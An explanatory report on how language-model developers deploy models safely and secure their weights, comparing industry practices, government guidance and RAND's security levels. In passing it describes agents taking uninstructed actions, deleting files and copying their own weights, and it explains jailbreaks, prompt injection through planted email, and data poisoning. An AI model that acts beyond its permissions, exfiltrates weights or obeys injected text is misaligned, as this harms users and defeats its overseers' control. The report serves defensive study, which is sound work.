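# Safe Deployment of Large Language Models and the Security Posture of Their Developers: What the Terms Cover

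## What deployment, security posture and safety testing mean

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. People use these models to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Safe deployment practices are the rules, access limits, filters, monitoring and response plans under which a developer makes a model available. A developer's security posture is the overall state of its defences, including what it protects, against whom, by what means, and how well it can detect and respond to an attack. The term "security posture" comes from government cybersecurity, where people used it to describe offices and networks long before they applied it to language models.

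Deployment practices and security overlap. A filter that blocks requests for malicious software is a deployment practice, and the lock on the server that holds the model is a security measure, but a limit on which websites the model can visit is arguably both.

### From training to users

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on guidance from over 100 experts. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

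Developers then fine-tune the model so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. Fine-tuning is further training on additional and usually more specific data. Customers also fine-tune models. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a general model to draft contracts. Someone with the weights can also use fine-tuning to remove the refusals.

Most people use a model through an app, such as a chatbot on a phone. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and get text back. In both cases, the text goes to servers run by the developer or its cloud supplier, where the model computes a reply. The customer receives the reply but not the model's weights. Because every request passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can screen and log requests, close accounts, or replace the model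 overnight.

The customer therefore uses more than the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Many safeguards are part of the surrounding system. One common type is the classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and flags or blocks a defined kind of content.

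A developer can also publish the weights. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and modify it, without sending anything to the developer. The download does not include the classifiers on the developer's servers, and the developer cannot take it back. Bengio and colleagues list several levels between a model that nobody outside the developer can use and one that everybody can copy, including access through a single app, access through an API, and an API that lets customers fine-tune. Each step towards openness gives users more freedom and the developer less control. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, opening an existing model to fine-tuning or releasing its weights can therefore count as a new deployment if the change is large enough to make the earlier safety reports inapplicable.

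Deployment means making a model available for use, either externally, to customers or anyone who signs up, or internally, to the developer's own staff. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), both come after a research stage in which the company trains and tests models inside sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what a program can access.

A developer's employees may have a model before any customer does, and they may use it as an agent, meaning a model with tools such as a web browser or a command line that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. An agent with access to the company's code can do damage without ever reaching a customer. Outsiders also know least about internal use, as Bengio and colleagues point out. OpenAI's framework covers some agents that only its own staff use, if those agents substantially extend what such systems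 can do.

### Attacks on a model, and layers of defence

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The attacker is the user, and the weak point is the model's training, which has to cover requests nobody has written yet. Developers train models to resist known jailbreaks, and attackers look for new ones. One crowd-sourced effort that Bengio and colleagues cite collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

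In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model will read on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The user is usually the victim. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message tells the assistant to forward the rest to a stranger. The person may never notice. The danger grows with the model's access, because an assistant that can send mail can leak the inbox, while one that can only summarise will produce a bad summary. Bengio and colleagues compile developers' own figures for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, which show the success rate of such attacks falling but still relatively high. The figures count whether an attacker succeeds within ten attempts, and an attacker who can automate the work could easily make more.

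Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before others do. The term has two senses that are easily confused. In ordinary cybersecurity, a red team simulates an intrusion into a company's networks. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a statement of security practice from an industry body of leading AI developers, uses the term in this sense. In AI safety, a red team more often looks for inputs that make the model misbehave. A company could do very well on one and badly on the other, because a model that resists every jailbreak can still be stolen, and one on a well-guarded server can still answer a dangerous question.

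No single measure stops all of these attacks, so developers use several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, so that if one layer fails another can still stop the attack. A chatbot might combine a model trained to refuse, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and a team that reviews suspicious accounts. The benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons. In an invented example, if three layers each independently missed one attack in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. If the same disguise worked against every layer, one in ten would still get through. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how much protection they provide.

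### Security posture

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the federal government's cybersecurity guidance, defines *security posture* as the security status of an organisation's networks, information and systems. The definition, which comes from a glossary for national security systems, bases this status on resources, including "people, hardware, software, policies", and on the ability to manage the defence and "to react as the situation changes". An organisation with strong protections but no plan for responding to a breach therefore has a weak posture.

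This is a working definition, and NIST's *Glossary* warns readers not to treat its entries as "official" or "preferred" for any sector. The Australian government's cybersecurity website defines *security posture* as the level of security risk that a system faces. The difference matters for AI developers. A developer with an excellent security team could still face high risk, because a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce attracts very capable thieves. Its posture would look good under NIST's definition, which describes what an organisation has, but might not under the Australian one, which describes how much danger remains.

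A security posture serves the three aims of information security, which the U.S. Code defines for federal agencies in *§ 3552. Definitions*. Confidentiality means preserving authorised limits on who may see information. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction. Availability means that people can access and use information reliably and on time.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability all apply to language models. Confidentiality covers the weights and customers' conversations with the model. Integrity covers the weights and the data used to train them. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, lists data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data to change how the model behaves. Availability covers the service and the backups from which a developer could restore a damaged model. A developer that publishes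 its weights gives up their confidentiality on purpose, but integrity still matters because people who download the weights need to know that nobody has altered them.

The same statute anticipates the term's current, wider meaning. Its definition of a security "incident" includes violations of acceptable use policies, the rules on what legitimate users may do with a system. AI companies therefore did not invent the idea that a person with a valid login can cause a security problem, but the scale of the harm such a person might do to people outside the organisation has changed.

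"Security posture" is also ambiguous about whose posture is meant. Security vendors mostly mean the posture of the organisation buying their services. SecurView's *Security Posture*, a typical vendor page, lists firewalls, antivirus software, access management and employee training as components. This list suits a hospital that uses a chatbot to draft letters, but it should also cover which staff may use the chatbot, what patient data they may paste into it, and which hospital systems it can open. The hospital cannot protect the model's weights, because it does not hold them, and it cannot retrain the model to refuse more requests.

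Those jobs belong to the developer, whose security posture covers the weights, the training computers, the staff with access to both, and the service customers use. The Frontier Model Forum describes the task as protecting models from theft and loss as well as misuse and exploitation. Either side can undermine the other's precautions, for example if the developer leaks conversations or the hospital gives the chatbot an administrator's password. If the hospital instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, it takes on most of the operational duties the developer would otherwise carry, including filtering and monitoring.

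### Three directions of protection

Applied to a developer, the term now covers protecting the model from theft and tampering, other people from users who misuse the model, and outside systems from the model's own actions. OpenAI's framework makes a similar division. It separates safeguards against a malicious user from safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, and it handles security controls separately by a similar method. These details may change, because OpenAI adopted this version of the framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it by August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has separate headings for safety mitigations and security risk management.

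**Protecting the model from theft and tampering.** An engineer about to join a rival might copy the model's weights to a personal drive. Companies faced this kind of theft before language models existed, and most of the remedies also predate them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends least privilege, which gives each person and program only the access their work requires, and a quorum rule, which requires two or more administrators to cooperate on any critical operation. Developers can also encrypt the stored weights and log who opens them.

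Some safeguards protect other people from misuse by users, such as a customer who asks a chatbot for a text message that poses as the recipient's bank. The customer hasn't broken into anything and may well have paid for the account. OpenAI lists three claims a developer might try to establish in such cases: that the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks, that monitoring catches abusers before they do harm on an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access would not abuse it. The third claim is the basis for trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else.

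**External safeguards against the model's own actions.** An agent asked to free up space on a laptop might delete the family photographs. This can happen without a thief or a malicious user. The cause might be a plain mistake, a bad goal instilled by training, or a prompt injection by an outside attacker. One remedy is containment, which limits what a running model can reach. An agent without permission to delete files could not have deleted the photographs. Containment also makes the agent less useful, and Bengio and colleagues note that a sandbox does not suit work in which the system must act directly in the world. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring system at about 20%.

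Deployment safeguards depend on keeping the model's weights secure, and one theft would undo most of the benefit of years of work on preventing jailbreaks. A thief who obtains the weights can run the model where no classifier reads the requests and no one can close the account, and can then train it to stop refusing.

### Testing and safeguards

Safety testing provides evidence about the risks a model poses, which safeguards are then meant to reduce. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested new models, could not rule out that these would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. The tests did not change what the models could do, so only the safeguards could change how much help a novice would get. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's aim as "measuring and protecting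 against severe harm", and the framework separates the two tasks into a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, how well they work and what risk remains. The distinction is not always clear. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards against a misaligned model includes the claim that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, which is a finding about the model and may not hold for its successor. Safeguards also need testing, because developers don't know how strong a filter is until someone has tried to get past it. Tests, in turn, need security. RAND advises developers to check the model's code and the test data for tampering, since a dangerous model could pass an altered test.

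## Two early lists of good practice: AI companies in 2022, cyber agencies in 2024

In June 2022 three companies that sold access to language models, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, published a joint recommendation on how to deploy them. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partner agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published guidance under a very similar title. The contents barely overlap. The companies wrote about customers who might do harm with a model, while the agencies wrote mostly about intruders who might steal or tamper with one.

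### The companies' recommendation

OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) gives the joint text, which is short: seven recommendations under three principles.

The companies' list begins with "Prohibit misuse". A provider should publish usage guidelines that forbid material harm, for example through spam, fraud or astroturfing (passing off an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion). The guidelines should also name the fields where using a model needs extra scrutiny and ban some high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics, which usually include race and religion.

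Rules don't stop people who are willing to break them, so the companies also call for systems to enforce the rules, and they name four tools. Two are content filtering and approval of applications before production access, which means the provider reviews what a customer has built before the customer can open it to the public. The third is a rate limit, which caps the number of requests an account can send in a given time. It would badly slow a fraudster who wants 100,000 personalised messages in a day, but it wouldn't hinder one who wants a single very good message. The fourth is monitoring for anomalous activity, which can catch abuse that a filter misses because it only shows up as a pattern. For example, the account behind a recipe app might start producing thousands of messages about an election, each of which might look harmless on its own.

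The companies named these tools but did not recommend how strict any of them should be. They wrote that they expected the recommendations to change significantly as commercial uses of language models developed.

The second principle, "Mitigate unintentional harm", concerns damage that nobody intends a model to do. The companies recommend comprehensive evaluation of a model's limitations, less bias in the training data, and training on human feedback to reduce unsafe behaviour. Because these measures don't remove every fault, providers should also document known weaknesses. The 2022 text thus treats evaluation as part of deployment practice, just like a content filter. It does not separate reports on a model's capabilities from reports on its safeguards, a split that OpenAI made later.

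The remaining principle is to "thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders". It covers diverse teams, public disclosure of what providers learn about safety and misuse, and the treatment of workers who label data and review outputs. Labellers, for instance, should be able to opt out of a given task. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied statements supporting the recommendation. Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford research centre on large AI models, called it a first step and wanted academics and civil society to have more say in the next ones.

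### The agencies' guidance

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is for organisations that run AI systems built by somebody else, on their own premises or in a private cloud. It does not cover organisations that only use a chatbot on its supplier's servers, and it mostly excludes developers. For design and development, it refers readers to *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and 22 other bodies published in November 2023. The NSA intended its guidance for defence contractors and the owners of national security systems, but expected other organisations with valuable systems and capable enemies to find it useful.

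The agencies treat a model as software, and many of their controls would be familiar to anyone who has run a sensitive database. The first control specific to AI is for the organisation to require the model's primary developer to provide a threat model, describing who might attack the system, how, and with what effect. The organisation then plans its own defences around it. The developer is the right party to ask because a buyer can learn very little about a model's weaknesses by inspecting its weights.

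The agencies recommend that an organisation inspect a new model in a separate, secure zone and scan it for malicious code before running it on its main network. A model file from an outside source can contain such code along with the weights.

The organisation should also confirm where the file came from and that nobody has altered it, using hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one number in a model will in practice produce a completely different hash, so the recipient can calculate the file's hash and compare it with the one the developer published. However, an attacker who can replace the file might also be able to replace the published hash. A digital signature deals with this because producing a valid one requires a secret key that only the developer holds. Neither check shows that the model was sound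 to begin with. If someone poisoned the training data before the developer signed the model and published its hash, the model will still pass both checks.

The agencies recommend allowing only a small set of privileged users to access the weights, under two-person control, so that one dishonest or careless administrator cannot copy the file alone. They also recommend storing the weights in a protected vault or a highly restricted part of the network, and disabling any communication features that the storage hardware does not need.

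The stored weights should also be encrypted, with the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that keeps keys separate from the data they unlock. Someone who steals a disk or a backup then cannot read the weights. This protects less against an intruder who already controls the server, because the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. That is one reason the agencies don't rely on encryption alone.

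The agencies advise running the model in an isolated environment, such as a hardened virtual machine, behind a firewall that allows only listed connections. This makes it harder for an intruder elsewhere on the network to reach the model, and for malicious code hidden in the model to reach the network. The agencies combine isolation with a "zero trust" approach, which assumes that a breach is inevitable or has already happened. They therefore advise the organisation to log the model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, set up automatic alerts, and be able to block a suspicious user or cut all incoming connections at once. The organisation should also watch for high-frequency or repetitive inputs, which may come from an automated attack.

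The last group of controls covers updates and rollback. The organisation should be ready to roll back to the last version known to work if an update causes trouble or an attacker compromises the system. Before it redeploys an updated model, it should run a full evaluation and confirm that the results of accuracy, performance and security tests are within acceptable limits, which the agencies leave each organisation to set.

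### What each list leaves out

The companies' recommendation contains nothing about theft. It includes the word "vulnerabilities", but the examples are bias and a tendency to write insecure code, which are faults in what a model produces. A company could follow all seven recommendations without protecting its model weights from theft.

This probably has more to do with the subject than with indifference to security. The companies based the text on their experience of providing models through an API, where the provider keeps the weights and the open questions are about customers. They hoped the principles would also help with other release strategies, including open-sourcing. The principle of documenting a model's weaknesses also applies to open-weight models, but the enforcement tools mostly do not, because they depend on requests passing through the developer's servers.

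The agencies come a little closer to covering misuse. In their conclusion, they list it with the theft of sensitive data as something their measures should reduce. But in their introduction they describe the misuser as a malicious actor who takes over somebody else's AI system and uses it to do harm. Their advice on checking inputs is likewise meant to protect the system from malicious text, such as a prompt injection. They want authorised users to have strong passwords, training in recognising phishing, and no more access than their role requires. They also recommend software that looks for unusual behaviour by insiders. They give no advice on what an authorised user may ask the model to do, on training the model to refuse, or on filtering harmful answers.

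This may not matter much for a defence contractor whose few hundred users have all passed background checks. But it would be a very large gap for a company that offers a chatbot to the public, because almost anyone can become an authorised user by signing up.

Neither list ties the strength of protection to a particular class of attacker, as RAND's security levels do for model weights. The agencies sensibly tell organisations to consider their own threat profile, but a reader still can't tell whether two-person control and a hardware module would stop a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service, or neither.

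### A bank with its own servers

Suppose a bank installs a language model on its own servers to summarise loan files and draft replies to customers. Another company trained the model, so the bank is the kind of reader the agencies had in mind. It starts by asking the developer for a threat model. If the bank is paying for a licence, it can make the threat model a condition of the contract. If it has downloaded an open-weight model, it has to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish. Either way, it can check the hash and signature, if the developer provides them, and examine the model on an isolated machine before putting it to use.

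The bank then encrypts the weights and requires two administrators for any access to them. These steps add very little protection if the model is an unmodified open-weight one. They matter more if the bank has fine-tuned the model on its own loan files, because the weights could then reveal information about customers. The UK NCSC and its partners warn that an attacker with access to a model may be able to reconstruct its training data, sometimes just by sending it queries.

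Now a loan officer with a valid login asks the model to sort applicants by their probable religion, judging from their names. Nobody has altered a file or stolen the weights. If the bank has followed the agencies' guidance, its logs will contain the request, but the guidance gives the security team no particular reason to look for it.

The companies' recommendation covers this case almost exactly. A bank that followed it would have banned the request in its rules and marked lending as a field that needs extra scrutiny. It might also have installed a filter to block such requests, or had someone monitor for them. The companies have a provider review what its customer has built. Here the provider is absent, so the bank has to run these tools itself and have someone on its staff do the review, for example before the mortgage department turns a tool that summarises applications into one that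 recommends which to reject.

A few months later the developer releases a new version. The bank follows the agencies' guidance and evaluates the new version's accuracy, performance and security, and it does better on all three. It could still have become worse at summarising applications from people who write in a second language. The bank has more reason to check for this if it also follows the companies' advice to assess limitations, which emphasises bias. If the bank misses the fault and customers complain, it can return to the old version the same day because it followed the agencies' advice on rollback.

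Both lists give the bank little guidance on letting the model move money. The agencies recommend a human in the loop as a failsafe for some deployments, and an isolated environment would limit which systems the model could reach. But the agencies wrote mainly about a system that produces answers, and the companies wrote about generated text.

### From the 2023 guidelines to the UK Code of Practice

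The November 2023 guidelines, on which the 2024 guidance builds, had a wider scope. Earlier that year, Lindy Cameron, the NCSC's chief executive, had warned about the dangers of adding security to AI systems as an afterthought, according to UK NCSC's *UK develops new global guidelines AI security*. The guidelines accordingly cover a system's whole life in four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The 2024 guidance expands on the last two.

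Some of the controls in the 2024 guidance are recognisable in the earlier text. For example, developers should compute and share hashes or signatures of a model's files as soon as they have trained it, and organisations should be able to restore a system to a known good state. The guidelines also advise anyone choosing an outside model provider to examine "that provider's own security posture", applying the older, organisational sense of the term to an AI developer.

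The 2023 guidelines contain slightly more about misuse than the guidance that followed. They recommend that providers tell users which uses are prohibited, put effective guardrails around a model's outputs "if necessary", and apply controls that prevent malicious use. They also recommend restricting the actions that an AI component can trigger, such as changing files, which would help the bank that wants its model to make payments. Each of these points gets a single line in a long text, even though the agencies had heard from people who dealt with misuse. OpenAI, a co-author of the 2022 recommendation, is listed as a contributor, along with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

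The guidelines also separate types of testing that the companies had grouped together. The agencies advise providers to release a model only after security evaluation, including red teaming. They treat tests for safety or fairness as "out of scope", which means providers should still carry them out but the guidelines do not cover how.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also builds on the 2023 guidelines. It is voluntary and has 13 principles, one more than the draft the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) put out for comment. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses, of which 80% supported the department's plan to publish a code and turn it into an international standard. The Code adds a fifth stage, the end of a system's life, when its owner should securely delete the model's data and configuration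 details.

The Code improves on the earlier texts mainly by assigning responsibilities. It distinguishes Developers, who create or adapt a model, from System Operators, who run one within their own infrastructure, and it marks each principle with the groups it mainly applies to. The bank is a System Operator. If it fine-tunes the model, it probably becomes a Developer too, since fine-tuning adapts the model. The Code also uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires Developers to release hashes for the model components they supply to others, and System Operators to test a system before they deploy it. It only recommends that both groups make users aware of prohibited uses.

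The Code is much less specific about protecting weights than the 2024 guidance. It requires Developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential, but mentions neither two-person control nor hardware modules. It also includes rate limits, which the companies had recommended in 2022 as a way to enforce usage rules. The Code instead uses them to make it harder for an attacker to reverse engineer a model through its API or to poison it quickly. A bank concerned about copying might therefore set a different limit from one concerned about spam.

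The UK government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos, to write the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. He states explicitly that the misuse of models is out of scope, which readers of the 2024 guidance have to infer. He adds that several of the Code's measures could still reduce misuse, including human oversight, access control, logging and rate limits. The Code and the guide were both to go to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). The law firm Hunton gives the planned standard's number as TS 104 223 in its summary, *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*.

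### Official guidance in late 2026

In the United States, NIST is working on a more detailed set of controls. It is adapting SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls for information systems, to AI through "overlays". NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls produced by tailoring a standard baseline. For example, the catalogue might require an organisation to restrict access to sensitive information, and an overlay could specify what that means for a file of model weights. NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

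Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was updated on 20 October 2026 but still lists only the concept paper and a discussion outline from January 2026. The update renamed the project because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal departments to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The outline covers predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts, so it would suit the bank's fraud detection system better than its language model. NIST plans separate overlays for language-model assistants, for agents and for AI developers.

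The overlay for developers may be the most interesting, because NIST (2025) describes how its security controls could be mapped to its draft advice on managing the misuse of powerful models. This would let a developer plan for both theft and misuse within one scheme. A separate NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Farmer (2026), in *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, reports that it appeared in December 2025 and that one of its three focus areas is securing the components of AI systems.

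The cyber agencies turned to AI agents on 1 May 2026, when the NSA, its US partner CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and agencies of the same four other countries published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance from the five countries specifically about such systems. According to NCSC-NZ, the New Zealand cyber agency, which co-wrote the guidance, it covers threats to an agent and risks that arise from the agent's own behaviour. The agencies recommend that organisations build in security controls from the outset and start with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*. The bank might therefore let its model draft payment instructions for some time before letting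 it send any.

Agents also use a lot of computing, which customers usually pay for by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. In October 2026, CISA and four allied agencies published advice on controlling this use. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes attacks that deliberately use up an organisation's tokens or trigger its rate limits, so that legitimate users lose access. A limit that protects the provider from abuse can therefore become a weakness for the customer, and the agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual alternatives ready.

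On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. The guidance from May had already addressed the risks of agents, though National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October practices the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on them. The October practices add a definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the system is the target.

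The practices include least privilege and tight limits on network connections, both of which were in the 2024 guidance, but operators should now apply them expecting agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. The agencies are particularly concerned about the copying of model weights. The 2024 guidance covered copying by an intruder or a dishonest employee, and the October practices also cover copying by the model itself. If an outsider uses prompt injection to make an agent copy the weights, however, the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed, so an operator may have to find the source of the instruction before it can classify the incident.

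## RAND's security levels for model weights

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would invest in protecting the weights of their unreleased models against hackers and dishonest staff, and would restrict access to the weights to employees whose jobs required it. The promise was voluntary and did not specify which attackers the protection had to stop, so a company could claim to have kept it even if its security could stop hobbyists but not a foreign intelligence service.

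RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024) provides a scale for comparing developers' security. It defines five classes of attacker and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. The scale covers the theft, copying or mimicry of the weights of frontier models, meaning models at least as capable as the best of their time. It does not cover tampering, misuse by customers, or models whose weights are already public.

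RAND focused on model weights because a thief who has them avoids almost all the cost of developing a model. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or bans.

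Few thefts or leaks of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted one leak of a leading model, Meta's language model in 2023, and arguably a second, a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had been sharing its weights with approved researchers, and Mistral's model got out through a customer with early access, so neither case was a break-in at the developer. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and the copying campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 targeted the models' outputs rather than their weights. The small number of public cases is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

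### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the resources a single operation can draw on. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, restates the definitions, and the table condenses them.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Examples | Matching level |
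|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
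| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

OC3 covers both criminal gangs and insiders such as a disgruntled researcher, who has far less money but already has a valid login. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

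The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends partly on how badly a state wants the particular model, which the developer may not know.

RAND then compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, drawing on published cases and on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The vectors fall into nine categories:

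- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery

The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. They rated eight vectors infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for at least one of the two state classes, so a company that plans only for criminals might never consider them. The scores are rough averages, and the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. The scores for states mostly assume a foreign state working in secret. A company would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government was willing to use its domestic powers to get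 them.

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. If a developer stores its weights very securely but an engineer leaves a second copy on a less secure server, a thief will presumably target that copy.

### What separates the levels

Each level has a benchmark that lists the minimum measures RAND estimates a system needs, including everything from the levels below. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the matching class of attacker, or most of its operations. RAND uses weaker wording for SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

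SL1 stops only trivial attacks, and a company can achieve much of it by using a modern cloud provider. SL2 mostly requires applying ordinary security practices well throughout the company: prompt software updates, guarded data centres, encrypted communications, outside reviews, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. SL2 does not aim to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

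At SL3, the company adds a programme to detect insider threats and assumes that an attacker may already have unexpected access. It hires an elite outside red team with substantial funding, gives the team access to the system's design and code, and has them test what a dishonest employee could do. It also monitors and secures its whole supply chain, including air conditioners.

At SL4 the company builds the protections at the most critical points into specialised hardware instead of trusting software or general-purpose hardware. It vets its investors, occasionally tests the integrity of its employees, and lets the security team refuse compromises that other departments want. SL5 requires the same level of protection as top secret US government information. Software and hardware must come from the company itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. If a critical system on the isolated network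 fails, staff may not connect an outside device to repair it, even if that means a longer outage.

The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and keeping the layers independent becomes harder as their number grows.

### Who can read the weights

In 2023 the companies promised to limit access to the weights, which means something different at each level. At SL1 the company gives access only to the groups of employees who need it and logs who used it. An engineer in one of those groups could still copy the file to a laptop. At SL2 the weights must stay on servers, and the company tracks every copy on its network and requires strong authentication, such as a hardware security key.

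At SL3, even authorised staff can't open the weights file directly. They work through a software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. Staff can still do most of their work with a model this way, because it doesn't require reading all of the weights. For example, a researcher could send the model questions or start a fine-tuning run. RAND also considers it critical at this level to reduce the number of people with access.

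SL4 moves the limits into hardware, which caps how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. Staff may not bring devices near those machines. The cap works because the weights are so much larger than the model's answers. If the cap were one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days, during which somebody might notice. A thousand-word answer takes up about six kilobytes, so the same connection could carry more than 150 of them a second.

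SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the processor. The encryption that the NSA and its partners recommended protects weights only while they are stored, and confidential computing addresses that gap. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on it as a next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. Nobody can recover an encryption key once it is lost. Everyone who enters the room is supervised, and even someone with full approval should be unable to take out a large amount of data.

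### Cost and disagreement

The main objection to the higher levels is that they would slow a company down. Some of RAND's experts argued that the weights can't be secure unless the company cuts the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. AI researchers often try out many ideas in quick succession, so requiring two approvals for each attempt could delay their work by more than the hours the approvals take.

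RAND replies that better interfaces can considerably reduce the conflict, because they let many people use a model that very few can copy. This seems right for routine work but less convincing for research that examines the weights directly. Some of the experts considered the output cap incredibly useful and nearly free, while others said it would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. The answer probably depends partly on the service, since a cap suits an internal research model much better than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

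The experts' disagreement about the benefits makes the costs harder to justify. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, and differed over details at SL3. For SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states, and the rest fell in between. The benchmarks for these two levels are therefore a compromise between fundamentally different views. RAND presents them as information for security teams, not as a complete standard.

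### The SL5 standard and the internet problem

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A company that sells access to a model must connect its customers to the machines that run it, and the strongest attackers may know of flaws in that connection that nobody else has found. RAND wanted new hardware to guard weights in production, similar to the modules that protect encryption keys but designed for AI.

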